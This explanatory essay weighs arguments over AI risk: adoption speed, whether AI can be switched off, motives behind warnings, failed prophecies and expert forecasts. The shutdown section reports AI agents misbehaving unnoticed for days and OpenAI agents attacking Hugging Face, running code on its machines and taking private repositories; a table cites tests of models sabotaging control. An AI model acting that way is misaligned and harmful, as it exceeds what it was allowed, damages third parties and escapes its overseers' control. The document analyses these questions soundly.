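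Criminals don't have to wait for widespread adoption. Suppose a million people try a new model in its first month and only 1% of them use it for anything demanding. An economist would hardly notice those 10,000 people, but if one in a thousand of them is a capable criminal, ten criminals have a new tool.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *AI as Normal Technology* to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. They accepted that people who want to do harm can skip the slow steps by which organisations adopt a technology. They said their argument about misuse rests on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. So anyone who cites slow adoption as a reason not to fear cyberattacks or bioweapons is using their argument about the economy in a way they reject.

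Thompson thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from releasing certain models. Kapoor and Narayanan think such action needs strong justification. They object most to rules that target harms nobody has yet seen, that burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and that bypass normal lawmaking. But they don't claim that existing institutions will cope without changes, and they warn that governments that fail to invest in defences may be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

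AI companies also adopt AI the fastest. They have the skills, face few rules that would slow them down, and can use a model before anyone else has it. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in about the time the Census figure rose four points. The two numbers measure very different things, and Anthropic's research has its own bottlenecks, but they show that the average firm's caution is a poor guide to how the firms that build the models behave.

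### Can people just switch it off?

A simpler argument for staying calm is that AI needs electricity, chips, cooling and technicians, all of which people control, so people can turn off any system that becomes dangerous. Steven Pinker, for example, sees this dependence as insurance. The dependence is real, but an off switch protects people only if somebody notices the danger in time, has access to every switch and can do without the system.

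AI is easiest to shut down when it runs in a single data centre, because the staff can cut the power. The British AI Security Institute stopped all its tests within an hour of noticing unusual data, but by then its agents had been misbehaving for three days. OpenAI took even longer to notice a problem. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July. Switching the agents off at that point couldn't undo the attack. According to Avcioglu, they had already run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

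Copies held by many people are much harder to stop. Suppose each holder independently has a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete the model. With ten holders, the chance that every copy disappears is about 90%. With 100 it is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. A complete shutdown is unrealistic once an open-weight model is popular. A partial shutdown may still help, because a copy on one rented machine can do far less than thousands of agents in a large data centre. Cloud companies can also cut off suspicious customers.

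In the third case, one company runs a service that hospitals and banks depend on. The switch is easy to find, but using it is expensive because so much relies on the service. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations while airlines cancelled flights. Suppose that shutting down an AI service for a day would cost $2 billion, and that a suspected fault, if real, would do $40 billion of damage, all of which the shutdown would prevent. The shutdown is then worth the cost only if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 5%. Early signs of trouble often don't justify a probability that high. A shutdown costs less if hospitals can still work on paper, because less depends on the service.

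Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act". According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, the bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models or throttle them (slow them down). Throttling could help in the third case, because a hospital may manage with a slow service but not without one. The bill would do little about copies that a company has already given away.

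Narayanan and Kapoor see the danger of relying on one system. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and they cite the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people used it. They would rather have many competing models, including open ones. That makes each failure smaller but a complete shutdown harder. They acknowledge the conflict, writing that open models would help govern normal technology but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible.

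### What each side expects, and when

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| When will self-improvement take off? | More likely a gradual rise in automation than a sudden moment | A self-reinforcing loop within 2 to 10 years of 2025 |
| Would it produce superintelligence? | No, because the main obstacles lie outside the system | Yes |
| When will AI transform the economy? | Over decades | Much sooner, once the loop has begun |
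| Can AI far outdo trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests? | No | Perhaps only a little at forecasting, but nothing puts the limit for either at the human level |
| Is control enough without alignment? | Yes, as far ahead as they can usefully plan | Only in the early stages |

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027. They said it would be much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices could lead to very different futures. The AI Futures Project finds this frustrating. It guesses that they expect 50 to 100 years to pass before anything stranger happens, based on their comparison with the gap between the first factories and electricity. Even then, it argues, some preparation would make sense now, just as earlier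 preparation would have helped the people who inherited climate change and antibiotic resistance.

The forecasting dispute is partly a misunderstanding. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make human beings the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that they meant trained teams with good data and software, not human biology, and that these teams will improve as AI does. They think elections are so unpredictable that such teams are already nearly as accurate as any forecaster could be. A fair test would therefore compare an AI system with people using simple software over many elections, since a single forecast could be right by luck.

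Self-improvement is the more important disagreement, and Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their position on it. In their 2025 guide, they said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. With that condition, the two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. They mainly disagree about whether the break is coming and whether obstacles outside the laboratory would still hold afterwards.

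Some critics think the word "normal" hides this. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads the view as allowing for something very like AGI within a few decades, and calls "normal" the wrong word for that. Yascha Mounk put a similar point to Narayanan in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, saying that a change on the scale of electricity still feels abnormal. Narayanan answered that he takes the technology very seriously. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that overlaps heavily with Alexander's, suggests that the original is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that wouldn't be evidence against it.

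Narayanan published the text of his Seoul talk on 13 July, the last day of the attack on Hugging Face, before anyone outside knew of it. In early September, *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, included one from August about the failure of AI agents to do open-ended research. No title on the list referred to the attack, though they may have discussed it elsewhere.

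## Arguments from commercial motive, failed prophecies and burden of proof

Some sceptics focus more on the people who warn about AI than on the technology itself. They argue that the AI industry profits from sounding powerful, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that earlier predictions of doom were wrong, and that nobody can test the new ones. Even if all of this is true, AI could still be dangerous, but the public would have less reason to rely on the warnings.

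### Who gains from the warnings?

Marx, a Canadian technology critic, advises caution about the industry's warnings because the companies may not be trustworthy sources on where the technology is heading. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. On this view, a warning also works as an advertisement, since a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Emily Bender complains in the same article that the media believe insiders too easily, whether enthusiastic or frightened, and leave critics in the "sceptics box".

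The industry's incentives are more mixed than this suggests. Frightening claims may attract investors, but they also attract regulators. Breakthrough Journal notes that some people see the calls for a slowdown as a way for companies to escape their enormous spending. Companies can also profit from calling a product safe, as most industries do. According to the Los Angeles Times, the press reported in September that a leaked draft of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is neither a typical advertisement nor strong evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

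A motive to exaggerate affects how much we learn from a warning. In this invented example, we give a danger a 10% chance before hearing from any of three witnesses.

| Witness | Chance of warning us if the danger is real | Chance of warning us if it isn't | Our estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns whatever the facts are | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Has some reason to exaggerate | 90% | 60% | 14% |
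| Has little reason to exaggerate | 90% | 30% | 25% |

The first witness's warning has no value as evidence, so it leaves our estimate at 10%. To lower the estimate, we would need evidence about AI itself.

Some people who warn about the dangers of AI have little to gain from a higher valuation of AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes Yoshua Bengio, an academic who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a non-profit research institute. Yudkowsky has a book to sell, but in it he argues that companies must not build superintelligence.

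Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation thread that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that executives who speak sensibly to the press express fear in private. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has since pledged to donate his equity.

Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of the companies, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Palisade found the interviewees through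 its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are sincerely alarmed, but they are not good evidence of how many insiders are.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

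The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

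The study is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. But Jack Stilgoe's complaint is mainly about governments, and a parliament has a fixed number of hours. The study surveyed people minutes after they read some headlines, and none of them had to divide a budget or decide which bill to debate, so it can't settle the argument about governments.

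People who want action on extinction risk may have their own reasons to talk about ordinary harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

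### Earlier predictions of doom

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces popular fears of technological apocalypse back to the end of the First World War, when writers across the West expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming. Civilisation is still here, so sceptics expect it to survive AI too.

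A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of what such a record is worth. If something has failed to happen in all of n similar cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at:

1 / (n + 2)

After 20 failed prophecies, the chance that the next prophecy comes true is about 4.5%, and after 100 it is about 1%. So even a long list of failures leaves a risk that most people would not accept for their families.

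The rule also requires us to choose a reference class, the set of cases we consider similar to AI. The record is reassuring if AI belongs with the technologies that people expected to end civilisation, but grim if it belongs with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones, which has driven many animals extinct. Neither comparison is close, because a steam engine doesn't make plans and no species has ever designed its own rival. Palladium itself accepts that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the general pattern.

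Learning from a record of survival is also difficult because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Imagine 100 safe planets, on which every civilisation survives, and 100 dangerous ones, on which 90% die out. Historians in all 110 surviving civilisations can truthfully write that every prophecy of their own extinction has failed.

Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. If each treats her civilisation as a random pick from the 110 survivors, the chance that she lives on a dangerous planet is only 9% (10/110), so survival is reassuring. Others argue that she could only have found a record of survival, so the record is no evidence either way and the chance remains 50%. This problem arises only for predictions of extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of witnesses, so failed predictions of that kind are ordinary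 evidence.

### Who has to prove what?

In remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that people who fear AI reason abstractly by adding "one dubious assumption after another". A conclusion becomes less likely with each uncertain assumption it depends on. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to be true and each has a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. The calculation changes if several separate routes lead to the same disaster, since blocking one leaves the others open.

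Optimists rely on chains of assumptions too. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions that guests drew on Lex Fridman's podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Yann LeCun's confidence, for example, depends partly on forecasts that everyone will have an AI assistant that filters out manipulation by other AI systems and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

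The usual rule in science is that whoever makes a surprising claim must support it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that wanted people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues for a lower standard when the possible harm is enormous. The case for this is easiest to see as a comparison of costs. A precaution that would remove a danger is worth its cost when:

probability of the danger × harm > cost of the precaution

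Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A $10 billion research programme that removed the danger would be worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.01%. A ban on advanced AI that cost $20 trillion in lost medicines and growth would be worthwhile only if that probability were above 20%. The burden of proof therefore depends on the action proposed. Weak evidence can justify research and inspections, but a permanent ban requires much stronger evidence.

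### Which claims can be tested?

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen objects that people who predict an AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and don't say what would prove them wrong. Michael Vermeer of RAND makes a similar complaint in the Los Angeles Times, calling forecasts of extinction "prophecies" that always include critical untestable assumptions.

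They are right that the final step can't be tested. Nobody can run a trial in which a superintelligence tries to kill everyone, and if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. But many of the earlier steps can be tested, including some of the most important to this dispute.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon do AI research without people | Experts accept agents' papers, and progress speeds up as people do less of the work | New models keep giving up on good ideas, even with more time and money |
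| Capable models tend to resist control | Sabotage continues under clear instructions, and in models that can't tell they are in a test | Sabotage becomes rarer as models become more capable, even in hidden tests |
| AI lets novices do dangerous biology | A large laboratory trial of newer models finds a big uplift on harmless tasks | Such a trial finds little or none |

Some experts have made predictions with a deadline. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 15% (0.9¹⁸). Five such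 years would therefore be evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, but not conclusive evidence, because the risks are related and governments may change course in the meantime.

Sceptics can also hold views that no evidence would change. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan (not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan) puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", though he expects AI systems to be improving themselves within a year. He argues that competition will stop any one system from taking control of the future. When Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than the attack on Hugging Face might change his mind, he said he already expected much crazier things.

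Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides seldom disagree about current facts and differ mostly over forecasts and what causes what, such as whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can bear on both, though some of it may arrive late.

### Whose predictions have held up?

Pinker's record on language models is poor, by Alexander's account. Alexander says that Pinker began to doubt in 2019, around the release of GPT-2, that such models would get much more intelligent. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get over such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and Pinker's side of that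 exchange by its blunders.

In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Whether he was wrong about the rate depends on the measure. The length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown roughly exponentially, but a test score that can't exceed 100% can't grow that way for long. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated the models. Alexander chose these examples to embarrass him, so they aren't a fair sample of his forecasts, but they all err in the same direction.

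Superforecasters made the same kind of mistake. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that they had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's 2022 tournament also produced the 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction. Underestimating AI at mathematics is a reason not to treat that estimate as the neutral answer, though it doesn't prove that the estimate is too low.

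People have also long expected too much, too soon. According to Prospect, some of the field's founders in the 1950s expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology to arrive by about 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity.

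Pinker pointed out in late November that 2027, the year in the title of *AI 2027*, was about six weeks away. Its writers had called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later. The extinction in the scenario happens in mid-2030, so it isn't a failed prophecy yet. Hinton has now set a shorter deadline, telling Congress that it has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams. If regulation still looks possible in 2028, he will have been wrong about the deadline, though not necessarily about the danger.

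So the sceptics have mostly underestimated what the models would learn to do, and many of those who warned of the dangers expected these abilities too early. Neither group has a track record of predicting extinctions.

### What experts expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

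News reports often leave out the assumption that AGI will come this century. If there is an 80% chance that it will, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. Under the same assumption, experts also gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, so a median of 2050 doesn't mean that they rule out the 2030s.

The same survey shows how quickly such forecasts can become outdated. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best agents would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

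AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of them, says that the group invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The group asked respondents how likely they thought AI progress was to wipe out humanity or lead to its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the previous round. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

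The question sets no date and combines extinction with a permanent loss of power, so a researcher who answers 10% may think extinction itself much less likely. The answers are from December 2024, before most of the progress and all of the incidents of 2026. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the forecast dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. AI Impacts defines both in terms of machines that beat human workers on quality and cost. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

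With a 10% response rate, it also matters who replied. Of the respondents, 51% gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as others to answer, the true share among all those invited would be about a third. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. As an example of how far self-selection can go, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% when asked an adapted version of the extinction question before the event began.
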